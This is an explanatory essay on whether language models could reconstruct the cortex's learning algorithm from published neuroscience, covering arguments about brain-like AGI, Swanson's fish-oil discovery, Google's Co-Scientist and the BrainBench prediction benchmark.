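# Language models as readers of neuroscience: could they find the cortical learning algorithm in the existing literature?

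## The proposal to assemble a cortical learning algorithm from published papers

The cortical learning algorithm is the hypothesised general procedure by which the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, changes its connections so as to predict, perceive and plan. Nobody knows what the procedure is, or whether there is only one. Some writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) think neuroscientists have already published the facts needed to reconstruct it. They think these facts are scattered across tens of thousands of papers, and that large language models (LLMs) could put them together faster than human theorists have. They have argued this mostly in informal online discussions, so the claim needs to be stated more precisely before anyone can test it. As of October 2026, nobody has reported a language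 model producing a working cortical learning algorithm.

### Why there might be one algorithm

A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a system in response to experience so that the system does better afterwards. In a network of neurons most of the change falls on the strengths of the connections, which neuroscientists call synapses and engineers call weights. The artificial kind of network goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Their network could compute, but it had no way to learn. The simplest rule for learning came a few years later from the psychologist Donald Hebb: a connection strengthens when the neurons at its two ends are active together. In symbols,

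$$\Delta w = \eta \, x \, y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, $\Delta w$ is the change in the connection's strength, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the pace. A rule of this type, stating how a synapse's strength changes with activity and other signals, is a plasticity rule. It falls well short of a full learning algorithm. It leaves open which neurons connect to which, what signals reach the synapse, and why billions of small local changes should add up to a brain that recognises faces.

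The human cortex is a few millimetres thick and has roughly six layers of cells. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on the safety of brain-like AI, counts about 100 million repeating units in it, each with its own layered set of neuron types and connection patterns. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the whole cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings.

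Several observations make this plausible. The layered pattern looks broadly alike in the areas that handle sight, hearing, touch and planning, which led the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle to suggest in the 1970s that all of them perform the same basic operation. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles sound, cells there came to respond to visual patterns. The genome is also too small to list the cortex's synapses one by one, so it has to encode a procedure for growing and tuning them. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte, while the cortex has something like 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes adds that people invented farming, computers and rocket ships with the same unmodified brain design, though none of these had any straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.

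None of this proves that the cortex is uniform. Neuroscientists still debate how localised brain functions are, and most accept some specialisation, according to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. Specialised areas could still share an algorithm, because the same algorithm will settle into a different state if its input is sound instead of light. But the more the areas differ from birth, the more there is to find besides the algorithm. The genome argument is also weaker than it might seem. One reader pointed out to Byrnes that the genome has ample room for twenty separate innovations, each hard to work out.

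Brain-like AGI means AGI that runs learning algorithms similar in their essentials to the brain's. It is usually contrasted with LLM-based AGI, which developers would reach by extending today's language models, which use an architecture called the transformer. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that as far as he can tell, transformers bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. Brains also differ in that they keep learning throughout life, which Nicolò Fusi and Subutai Ahmad discuss in a Microsoft Research podcast. Still, the two kinds of AGI differ only in degree. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the discoveries behind modern chatbots as a family tree running from the neural networks of the 1950s to the transformer of 2017 and beyond. On that picture,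 AGI will very likely still use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and the remaining dispute is over how far back in the tree the new branch starts.

### How papers get into a language model

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over a text of $N$ tokens the quantity to reduce is

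$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and $e^{L}$ is the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among twenty tokens. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to solve problems that have checkable answers.

A model trained this way has already taken in a good deal of neuroscience. There are two common ways to give it more. In fine-tuning, engineers continue the training on a smaller collection, such as two decades of neuroscience journals, which changes the weights. The model absorbs regularities across the whole collection, but nobody can easily trace an answer to a particular paper. Retrieval does not change the weights. A search program picks passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's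 input, where the model can use their exact wording. The search is the weak point, because a hundred thousand papers of ten thousand tokens each make a billion tokens, so the program has to pick a small part, and it can only pick what resembles the question. It may well miss the decisive finding if that is in a paper on an apparently unrelated subject.

Byrnes attributes the power of LLMs almost entirely to imitation of human text, and he expects that to bring strong abilities quickly and then a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. This ceiling does not by itself rule out finding a cortical algorithm, because the proposal's premise is that the necessary facts are already known. It becomes a problem if connecting those facts takes a kind of thinking that the training text rarely shows, and one can look at actual cases to see whether it does.

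### The argument step by step

The proposal grew out of a disagreement about what is holding brain-like AGI back. One side wants to scan the brain of a small mammal down to its individual connections, copy the design, and then scale it up. Supporters of working from published papers don't think the main obstacle is a lack of more complete scans. Their argument is roughly as follows, though they usually leave the first premise unstated.

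1. Some learning procedure, common to the members of a species and probably to mammals in general, accounts for most of what the cortex can do. A machine running its essentials would be brain-like AGI.
2. Neuroscientists already know enough about mammalian brains, and about the features that stay the same from one animal to the next, to reconstruct that procedure.
3. What they lack is an understanding of the findings they already have, which lie scattered across tens of thousands of papers.
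4. Even a good understanding will leave doubt about which biological details matter. Researchers therefore need to build efficient emulations that keep the critical details and drop the rest, and to discover which are which by running many experiments in parallel.
5. Language models are good enough, or soon will be, to help a great deal with both the reading and the experiments.
6. So brain-like AGI could arrive without a new map of the brain, and even if LLMs themselves stop getting better with scale (one supporter, writing before the model releases of 2025, gave 2026 to 2028 as the likely dates).

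Premise 5 is modest, since "help a great deal" is a much weaker claim than "find the answer". The argument is most likely to fail at premise 2, the claim that the facts are already in print. The call for parallel experiments implicitly weakens that claim, because if emulations are needed to settle which details matter, the papers alone don't determine the algorithm.

How much this weakens the proposal depends on how many questions the papers leave open. Suppose each open question is a yes-or-no choice about some detail, such as whether a certain cell type carries an error signal. Twenty such choices give $2^{20}$ candidate designs, or about a million, which a well-funded group could conceivably sample if each test were cheap. Fifty choices give about $10^{15}$, too many to search by brute force with any amount of parallel computing. Language models would therefore have to either read well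 enough to answer most of the questions before the search begins, or guide the search well enough that most of the designs never need to be tested.

Steering requires a signal that says when a candidate is getting warmer, and it isn't obvious that there would be one. Two readers of *Foom & Doom 1* took opposite sides on this. One reasoned that evolution works by local search, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared, and a partial copy should therefore do something worthwhile. The other compared the job to copying a modern steam engine one piece at a time. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, yet someone who copies the finished version part by part may see no motion until the last part goes in. Both points seem right to me as far as they go — 

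the evolutionary argument shows that some order of assembly gives a steady signal, and the steam engine shows that researchers working backwards from a finished brain may not hit on that order.

### Two objections and a reply

Sceptics have raised two objections. One is that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has long employed neuroscientists, so if the answer were in the literature, there is a good chance DeepMind would have found it.

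The laboratory did initially look to neuroscience. Its 2013 system for playing Atari games partly echoed two findings about the brain, the replay of experience in the hippocampus and learning driven by dopamine, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Its chief executive gave early talks on a systems-neuroscience approach to building AGI. By around 2020, however, many people in AI had accepted what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with a lot of computing power beat hand-crafted detail, including detail taken from the brain. Interest in the brain faded because other methods were working, not because a search of the literature had failed.

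A little arithmetic shows how much turns on this. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering DeepMind, that the answer is in print, and let $d$ be the probability that DeepMind would have found it if it were. After learning that DeepMind hasn't found it, the probability that it is in print falls to

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Starting from even odds, a thorough search with $d = 0.9$ brings the figure down to about 9%. A patchy search with $d = 0.2$ only brings it down to 44%. (These inputs are purely illustrative.)

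Supporters of the proposal reply, in effect, that $d$ is small. DeepMind employs a tiny fraction of the scientists who have worked on the brain, and even all those scientists together haven't tested every reasonable idea. Researchers concentrate on popular approaches and rework old ideas, which leaves large areas unexplored. One supporter compared DeepMind's coverage of biology to a single rover's coverage of Mars. This is a fairly convincing answer to the DeepMind objection.

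It is a much weaker answer to the other objection, that the literature doesn't contain the way neurons learn. Engineers train artificial networks by backpropagation, which computes the error at the output and passes it backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change. The sceptic holds that real neurons don't learn this way and that nobody has published how they do. One of the attempted alternatives is the forward-forward algorithm, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, so no error has to travel backwards. The sceptic thinks this algorithm hasn't achieved much.

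On this view, neuroscientists are like engineers who have full plans for an airliner but whose metal is too weak to make a wing. More plans won't help the engineers, who should put all their effort into better metal. For neuroscience, that would mean watching connections form in a living animal while it learns. A store of untested ideas doesn't answer this objection, because ideas can't replace missing measurements. Finding out what the literature does lack requires evidence, which the aircraft comparison doesn't provide.

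The sceptic also thought that if progress has to come in one large jump, language models won't contribute much until they can produce ideas at least as novel as the forward-forward algorithm. Until then, people will do nearly all of the inventing. The sceptic allowed for a middle position in which an AI system reads everything, works out what is missing and suggests biological experiments to supply it. That would still be a large contribution, but the pace of the work would depend on how quickly laboratory and animal experiments could be done.

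### Byrnes on why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes takes up a broader version of the DeepMind objection, that if a different and far more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it. He concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely arrive as sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier. But he gives examples where something like that did happen, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, baseball's "torpedo bat" of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also argues that the lack of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, doesn't show that the proof must be intricate, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to discover. He says his strongest argument is the cortex itself, which he regards as an existence proof that important ideas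 about learning remain undiscovered.

His examples differ in whether they required new discoveries. Wheels and suitcases both existed long before anyone sold them together, and Bitcoin combined cryptographic techniques that were mostly already public. A good enough reader of the existing record might have put either together. Nuclear chain reactions required new physics, as Byrnes acknowledges in a note, so nobody could have worked one out in 1900 by reading. The list supports the idea that a simple and valuable discovery can go unmade for years. But it is not evidence that the cortical algorithm can be assembled from published work, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it is.

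Byrnes notes that dozens of theories try to explain what each cortical layer does, and that they all disagree with each other. He expects a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers to become useful once people understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out, because researchers who get stuck could then look up the brain's many smaller tricks and add them. The literature proposal is much harder, because it requires getting the outline itself from the papers. One commenter doubted even Byrnes's weaker claim. He or she thought it possible but unlikely that everything would come together from the neuroscience literature once the outline was known, and expected the remaining algorithmic work to take a good while.

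Byrnes is more reserved about language models than the proposal's supporters. He thinks they will probably be a helpful tool in finding the new kind of AI, like Google search or the PyTorch programming library, but he doesn't expect them to become autonomous researchers on a par with people. He made this forecast in 2025 about systems that change quickly, and he says he could be wrong about how far they will go.

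Another reader disputed the existence proof itself, arguing that biological networks are so strange that people might not recognise a familiar algorithm even if the cortex were running one. The reader cited the researcher Beren Millidge for the view that machine learning researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. If that is right, a language model searching the literature might find a method that engineers already use, which would be a real result for neuroscience but would do little to speed up AGI.

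### Four tasks that go by the name of synthesis

Synthesis means combining findings from many papers into a claim that appears in none of them. It covers at least four tasks, and a system can be good at one and useless for another. A familiar set of results illustrates the differences. Many cortical synapses strengthen if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaken if the order is reversed.

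A system can predict the result of a new experiment. For example, it might forecast whether the strengthening will still occur when researchers repeat the same measurement with a drug that blocks one type of receptor. The forecast is easy to check, either by running the experiment or by backtesting, which means giving the system only what people knew up to a certain date and scoring its predictions against later results. But a system can forecast well just by learning how experiments of this type tend to turn out, without any account of why.

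A system can also propose a link between separate findings. For example, it might combine the timing results with work on dopamine and suggest that a pulse of dopamine a second later determines whether the synaptic change lasts. This is called literature-based discovery if nobody had connected the two bodies of work before. The proposed link is a hypothesis that a laboratory still has to test. Even if it is correct, it may explain very little about what the synaptic change does for the animal.

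Fitting an equation starts from measurements instead of prose. The aim is a formula that relates the change in a synapse's strength to the time gap between the firing of the two neurons it connects. In program search, a language model writes candidate formulas as short programs, a fixed test called the scorer gives each one a numerical score, and the best candidates guide the next attempts. A formula can match the data closely and still misdescribe the process that produced them, so a high score for prediction doesn't guarantee mechanism recovery, which means finding the actual process.

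Specifying an algorithm that learns requires far more than any of these. Someone has to write down the plasticity rule, the wiring, the signals that reach each synapse, the starting state and how they all work together, in enough detail to run. Then they have to start it from random settings, feed it experience and see whether it acquires abilities that nobody programmed in. Byrnes sets the same standard when he says that a correct and complete theory of the cortex, together with the structures it works with, could be turned into a simulation that sees, speaks, reasons and controls a body. The literature proposal is a claim about this task, so good predictions, new links and accurate equations support it only to the extent that they narrow down what such a specification has to contain.

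## Hypotheses assembled from separate papers: Swanson's fish oil and Google's Co-Scientist

The best-known early discovery made purely by reading concerned fish oil. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two groups of medical articles that had developed separately. One group, 25 articles by his later count, reported that dietary fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it less viscous. The other, 34 articles, discussed how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might help Raynaud patients, which according to Swanson nobody had proposed before. Their reference lists didn't show the connection, so someone following citations would probably have missed it.

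### The A–B–C scheme and the clinical test

Call fish oil A, blood viscosity B and Raynaud's syndrome C. Some papers connect A to B, others connect B to C, and the reader infers a connection from A to C. The direction of each effect matters. Fish oil lowers viscosity ($-1$) and high viscosity makes the symptoms worse ($+1$), so the predicted effect of fish oil on the symptoms is

$$(-1)\times(+1) = -1$$

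which means fewer symptoms. This is a reason to run a trial and not much more. If a realistic dose lowered viscosity by 5% and patients only noticed a change of 20%, both links would be true and the treatment would still fail. (Those percentages are invented.) Fish oil might also do something else that cancels the benefit.

Someone who already suspects that A and C are related can look for the B terms that both literatures mention. Starting from C alone is much harder because the number of possible routes multiplies. If Raynaud's syndrome is connected to 500 intermediate terms, and each of those to 500 more, there are 250,000 routes. Most pass through terms as general as "inflammation" and are worthless. *Ideometrics*, a review of methods for generating and ranking ideas, describes how Swanson and Neil Smalheiser built a program called Arrowsmith around this logic, and how later tools such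 as LION LBD automated the search for B terms. People still had to decide which of the resulting links were worth testing in an experiment.

Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's was tested in a clinical trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reports a double-blind study that randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. The fish-oil group took 12 capsules a day, which together contained about 4 grams of eicosapentaenoic acid, an omega-3 fatty acid. In an earlier summary, which Swanson quoted, the researchers concluded that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm", the sudden narrowing of blood vessels. The full paper limited the benefit to primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another underlying disease.

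The prediction held up in one small trial. But the trial compared fish oil with a placebo, so it tested the link from A to C, not whether viscosity was the reason for it. The researchers said they ran the trial because omega-3 fatty acids help blood vessels respond when the blood supply is restricted, "among other effects". That reasoning is close to Swanson's but not the same, and it could have led specialists to the trial without his analysis.

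### Counting terms in neuroscience abstracts

Jessica Voytek and Bradley Voytek applied a similar idea to the brain in *Automated Cognome Construction and Semi-automated Hypothesis Generation* (2012). They took a list of terms for brain regions, mental functions, diseases and the like, and had a program count how often each pair appeared together in more than 3.5 million scientific abstracts. A standard way to turn such counts into a strength of association between terms $i$ and $j$ is

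$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of papers that mention each term and $n_{ij}$ is the number that mention both. The result runs from 0, if the terms never meet, to 1, if they always do. A promising gap is a triangle with two strong sides and one very weak one.

Voytek and Voytek gave the example of serotonin, the striatum and migraine. Serotonin is a chemical messenger, and the striatum is a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. Serotonin appeared with the striatum in almost 4,800 papers and with migraine in more than 2,900, but the striatum and migraine appeared together in only 19. They suggested that research linking the striatum to migraine may have been overlooked.

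They did not test the suggestion themselves, and it has had no follow-up comparable to the fish-oil trial. Brain-imaging researchers reported in 2011 that parts of the striatum respond less to painful stimulation in people with frequent migraines than in people with occasional ones. That makes the link look reasonable, but the finding came from comparing patients and shouldn't be credited to the word counts.

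A gap of this kind can also have dull explanations. The striatum consists mainly of the caudate nucleus and the putamen, and a migraine paper that uses only those names isn't counted under "striatum". Serotonin acts in most of the brain, so two things can both be connected to it without being closely related. Perhaps somebody looked for the link, found nothing and never published. An abstract that reports an effect also counts the same as one that reports no effect, so the count can't supply the plus and minus signs that Swanson's argument needed.

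Swanson read the papers, which limited him to a few dozen. The Voyteks' program covered millions of abstracts without reading any of them in the ordinary sense. Language models are attractive because they might be able to read the literature at that scale.

### How Co-Scientist produces a hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist is the most prominent attempt so far. Google DeepMind (2026) announced its publication in *Nature* on 19 May 2026 and opened the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of "agents", instances of Google's Gemini model given different instructions.

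A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints. The generation agent searches the literature and simulates a debate among scientists to produce the first hypotheses. The reflection agent reviews them for plausibility and novelty. It can search the web, and when Gottweis and colleagues tested the components separately, they found that this helped stop the system from inventing ideas that seemed new but were implausible. The ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, and the evolution agent rewrites and combines the better ones for another round. Another agent groups near-duplicates, and a final one passes recurring criticisms back to the others.

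The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A in a match is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. After each match the winner gains points and the loser drops some, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that appeared later in a run had higher ratings than those that appeared early. But the judge in these matches is a language model. A rising rating shows that the system is getting better at producing hypotheses that a language model prefers, and no laboratory result enters the calculation.

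Human experts were more lukewarm. For 11 research goals, they ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would give 2.5, so if there were no ties, the other three averaged about 2.55. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions. These results also date from around early 2025, and the models now available are far stronger than the ones compared.

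Laboratory tests are better evidence. In one, the system searched 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer for drugs that might work against a cancer they weren't developed for. Oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia and selected some for testing. Several of the proposed drugs and combinations killed leukaemia cells in a dish. This is useful, but there are only about 78,000 pairs of drug and cancer, which could all be listed in advance. Gottweis and colleagues call the cell experiments a viability check and no substitute for preclinical and clinical work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns more generally that a hypothesis's readiness for an experiment can easily be mistaken for a larger discovery than the evidence supports.

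### The bacterial elements that borrow tails

The case that drew the most attention came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa, biologists at Imperial College London. They study stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It has a protein head, the capsid, which holds its DNA, and usually a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. The cf-PICIs carry genes for their own small heads but not for a tail. They still turn up in many bacterial species, which is odd because any one phage tail fits only a narrow range of hosts.

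The laboratory took years to work out the answer. When an infected bacterium bursts, it releases cf-PICI heads that contain DNA but have no tails. These heads pick up loose tails from various phages, and the tail a head picks up determines which species it can enter. Penadés and Costa had not yet published this when they asked Co-Scientist the question. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs, namely that the elements use tails from diverse phages to widen their range of hosts. The system took days, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*.

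This was effectively a backtest that used an unpublished result instead of a later one. Costa said in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* that the team had kept the manuscript secret because they wanted to patent the hybrid particles, so the text seems unlikely to have leaked into the model.

The match was also partial. Penadés said in the same interview that the system gave "just the final picture". It proposed that heads interact with different tails but didn't say how or when. When the biologists asked it how the particles form, he thought the reply was "crap". But the system did recommend studying the adapter and the connector closely. These two proteins help join head to tail, and the laboratory had already found that swapping them changes which tails a head can bind.

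The system's other hypotheses were of mixed value. One was that the elements might also travel by conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA between bacteria in contact. Neither biologist had considered this, although Costa is an expert on conjugation. They have started to work on it. Another was that heads with no tail might enter cells, but the laboratory's control experiments ruled this out.

### How much was already in print

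*New Scientist* raised the main objection in March 2025. Penadés's group had published a 2023 paper whose title included the finding that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature, and the magazine reported that the researchers had given Co-Scientist that paper. If so, the system already had the idea of stolen tails and only had to add that they could come from many different phages. The researchers had missed this step because they assumed that the elements picked up tails only inside the infected cell. The step would have been easier for a reader that overlooked this assumption, whether or not it understood why the assumption was wrong.

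Penadés didn't really dispute this. He told the magazine that everything had been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together. In the podcast he called the problem a perfect test, "lucky" for Google and for his own group, because biologists had known the relevant facts for decades. They knew that tails determine the host and that heads and tails from different phage mutants can combine in a test tube. But his group had not been willing to doubt that whatever comes out of a burst cell is a complete, infectious particle. He judged that so far the system was connecting existing findings much more than thinking of something completely new.

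He and Costa also replied that they had given the same input to several other language models, and none of them came up with the right answer. Penadés recalled that one system failed even after finding the preprint that by then contained the answer. This suggests that the step wasn't trivial for the models of early 2025, even with the relevant papers at hand. It doesn't show how often Co-Scientist manages such a step, because Penadés tested it on a question whose answer he already knew.

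Co-Scientist did worse on a second question from Penadés's laboratory. Plasmids are small loops of DNA that move between bacteria, and most of them lack the short sequences that would let phages package and carry them. The group had an unpublished explanation for this, roughly that a plasmid does better if it doesn't move too much. Co-Scientist's hypotheses mostly relied on the view that plasmids are selfish elements that would move if they could. Penadés found the hypotheses clever but wrong, and he blamed the literature, where the selfish view dominates. The system had ignored a mistaken assumption on the first question, but it adopted one here. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the failure should worry anyone hoping to learn about the cortex this way, because popular views in neuroscience may also be wrong.

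The person asking can also contribute to the result by narrowing the question. In a separate test of Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis, Gary Peltz of Stanford used a single prompt. He told PsyPost, in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that he had carefully prepared it to specify both the biological mechanisms to explore and the experimental method. Penadés's question was similarly narrow, but nobody knows how to ask about the cortical learning algorithm so narrowly.

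### What a chain of associations leaves out

These cases are strong evidence that a link between two published facts can go unnoticed for years and that a good enough reader, human or machine, can find it. That gives some support to the idea that a language model could find the cortical learning algorithm in the existing literature, but a list of correct links isn't enough to specify an algorithm that runs.

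Take the earlier example of a link between synaptic timing and dopamine, in which a later pulse of dopamine makes a synaptic change last. Neuroscientists have in fact proposed this. To simulate it, one needs something like

$$\Delta w = \eta \, D \, e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $D$ is the size of the dopamine signal, $t$ is the delay between the synapse's activity and the dopamine, and $\tau$ says how slowly the synapse's readiness to change fades. If the reward comes after 2 seconds and $\tau$ is 1 second, about 14% of the readiness remains. If $\tau$ is 10 seconds, 82% remains, so the synapse changes six times as much. The association between dopamine and learning is equally true in both versions. It also doesn't say which synapses follow the rule, or whether a dip in dopamine should weaken them.

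Things get harder when several parts act at once. Take Hebb's rule, $\Delta w = \eta x y$, for a neuron with one input, and let the neuron's activity be $y = wx$. Each pairing then multiplies the strength of the connection by $1 + \eta x^2$. If that is a 1% increase, a thousand pairings make the connection about 21,000 times stronger. A stronger connection makes the neuron more active, which strengthens the connection further. In 1982 the computer scientist Erkki Oja showed that one extra term prevents this:

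$$\Delta w = \eta\,(xy - y^2 w)$$

With a single input the connection now settles at a strength of 1. (With many inputs, the neuron comes to respond to the direction in which they vary most, so the same term that prevents the runaway growth also gives the neuron something useful to compute.)

A literature search would easily find that joint activity strengthens synapses and that neurons can weaken their synapses. But whether the combination is stable depends on how fast each process acts. Strengthening can happen within minutes, while some of the best-studied forms of scaling back take hours or days, too slow by themselves to stop the growth in time. Some faster process must also be involved, and theorists have proposed several. Knowing that strengthening and scaling are connected doesn't help in choosing among them. Systems that write whole theories from thousands of papers may do better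 than ones that propose single links, but they would also have to account for how fast each process acts.

Hypotheses about how the cortex learns may also be harder to test than Co-Scientist's hypotheses about the bacterial elements. Penadés stressed that all five of those were easy to test. Once his group had the idea of loose tails, the experiments went very quickly, because they could mix heads with tails and see whether DNA moved. But if a simulation of the cortex combines the right rule for strengthening synapses with the wrong rule for scaling them back, the network will fail without showing which rule was wrong.

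## BrainBench: predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

BrainBench is a backtest that compares how well language models and human experts predict the results of already published neuroscience experiments. The psychologists Xiaoliang Luo and Bradley Love made it with a large group of neuroscientists. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* that the models picked out the real result 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the experts. Each of the fifteen models beat the expert average.

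Those models came out in 2022 and 2023 and are very weak by the standards of October 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a language model can do now. BrainBench is still worth a close look because the same group followed it with several studies of why the models scored as they did.

### Two abstracts, one of them altered

Each item pairs a real 2023 abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered version that has the same background and methods but different results. The altered version might reverse the direction of an effect, so that "decreases" becomes "increases", or swap the roles of two brain regions. Neuroscientists on the team wrote 200 of the altered versions, and the language model GPT-4 wrote another 100.

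The altered version had to be wrong about the brain but still logically coherent. That often took several changes, because if a decrease was changed to an increase, a later mention of "this decrease" would reveal the edit. GPT-4 also had instructions to avoid alterations that might be true anyway. For example, if a brain-scanning study of learning mentions only the hippocampus, replacing it with the striatum might not make the result false, because the striatum may have been active too.

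The team recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter, and kept 171 after excluding people who failed the two control questions, never moved the rating sliders or admitted to cheating. Most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or faculty, and they averaged about ten years of experience. Each participant judged nine pairs and rated their confidence and expertise for each pair. The team excluded any answer where the participant recognised the study.

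The human score rose to 66.2% when only the fifth of responses with the highest self-rated expertise was counted. But self-ratings in that fifth started at around 50 out of 100, according to the supplement by Luo and colleagues, so even these people were mostly not specialists in the question. The models therefore beat working neuroscientists who were reading somewhat outside their own topic. We don't know how the models would have done against the few people who study exactly that topic.

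### How a model chooses

The models did not answer a question in words. The researchers gave each model the two abstracts separately and measured the perplexity of each, $\mathrm{PPL}(X) = e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of abstract $X$. The less surprising abstract counts as the model's choice:

$$X_{\text{chosen}} = \begin{cases} X_{\text{orig}} & \text{if } \mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{orig}}) < \mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{alt}}) \\ X_{\text{alt}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

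Suppose both versions are 200 tokens long, and the average of $-\log p$ is 2.300 for the first and 2.315 for the second. The perplexities are $e^{2.300} \approx 9.97$ and $e^{2.315} \approx 10.12$, so the rule picks the first. The averages differ by only 0.015 because the versions share most of their words, but over 200 tokens that adds up to 3 units of log probability, which makes the first abstract about $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable as the second. The size of the gap in perplexity serves as a measure of the model's confidence.

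Random guessing gets half the pairs right, so the gap between the experts' and the models' raw scores looks smaller than the gap in what they knew. If a test-taker knows the answer for a fraction $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2s - 1$. By this rough estimate, the experts knew the answer for about 27% of the pairs and the models for about 63%.

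The models outscored the human experts in all five branches of neuroscience tested, from molecules to behaviour. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as models with ten or twenty times as many. Versions tuned for conversation did 2 to 4 points worse than the untuned originals. Luo and colleagues suspect that the tuning impairs scientific inference.

They also argue that language models' tendency to blend many half-remembered papers is useful here. It leads models to make up citations when someone asks for a reference, but blending many noisy papers is roughly what one wants when predicting the result of a new experiment.

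### Checks on the score

To test whether the models did well just by noticing which version of the changed sentence sounded more natural, the researchers showed them only the sentences that contained the altered results. Accuracy fell a great deal, so the models must have been using the background and methods as well. When the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same branch of neuroscience, the models did worse than with the proper abstract but better than with no context. Some of the benefit of context therefore comes from the general neuroscience setting, and the rest from the details of the particular study.

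These checks don't rule out that the models used clues in the way the abstracts were written. Scientists write their abstracts after they know the result, and they choose the background to fit it. An opening sentence such as "the role of this region in memory remains controversial" may precede one kind of finding more often than another, and a model that has read hundreds of thousands of abstracts could learn this pattern. Removing the context would remove this clue too. The experts saw the same sentences, so the comparison is fair in that sense. But predicting a result from a finished abstract is probably easier than predicting it from a plan written before the experiment, which is what a laboratory would have.

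The obvious worry is that the models had seen the real abstracts in training. Luo and colleagues looked for this with a ratio,

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{ZLIB}(X)}{\mathrm{PPL}(X)}$$

The numerator measures how poorly the text compresses with zlib, a standard file-compression program that isn't trained on other documents. If a text compresses poorly but the model predicts it well, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed this pattern clearly, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't.

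This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the ratio also failed to separate papers known to be in the training data of Galactica, a model built for science, from papers known to be absent. Luo and colleagues infer that models store a paper seen once as part of a general pattern. They may be right, but the ratio can't show that a paper was absent from the training data if it fails to detect papers known to be there.

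Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, and the dates are the more convincing evidence against it. Llama 2's main training text ended in September 2022 and Galactica's in July 2022, while the abstracts appeared in 2023. Some could have appeared earlier as preprints, but then the models should have done better on abstracts from the start of 2023 than on those from the end, and three of the largest models showed no such trend.

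Luo and colleagues sorted each model's choices into 20 groups by confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model, as it did for the experts. This property, called calibration, could let a laboratory act on the confident forecasts and ignore the rest.

The items that were hard for models also tended to differ from those that were hard for people. An item counted as harder for the experts if more of them got it wrong, and as harder for a model if the model assigned a lower probability to the real version relative to the false one. The correlation in difficulty averaged 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the experts.

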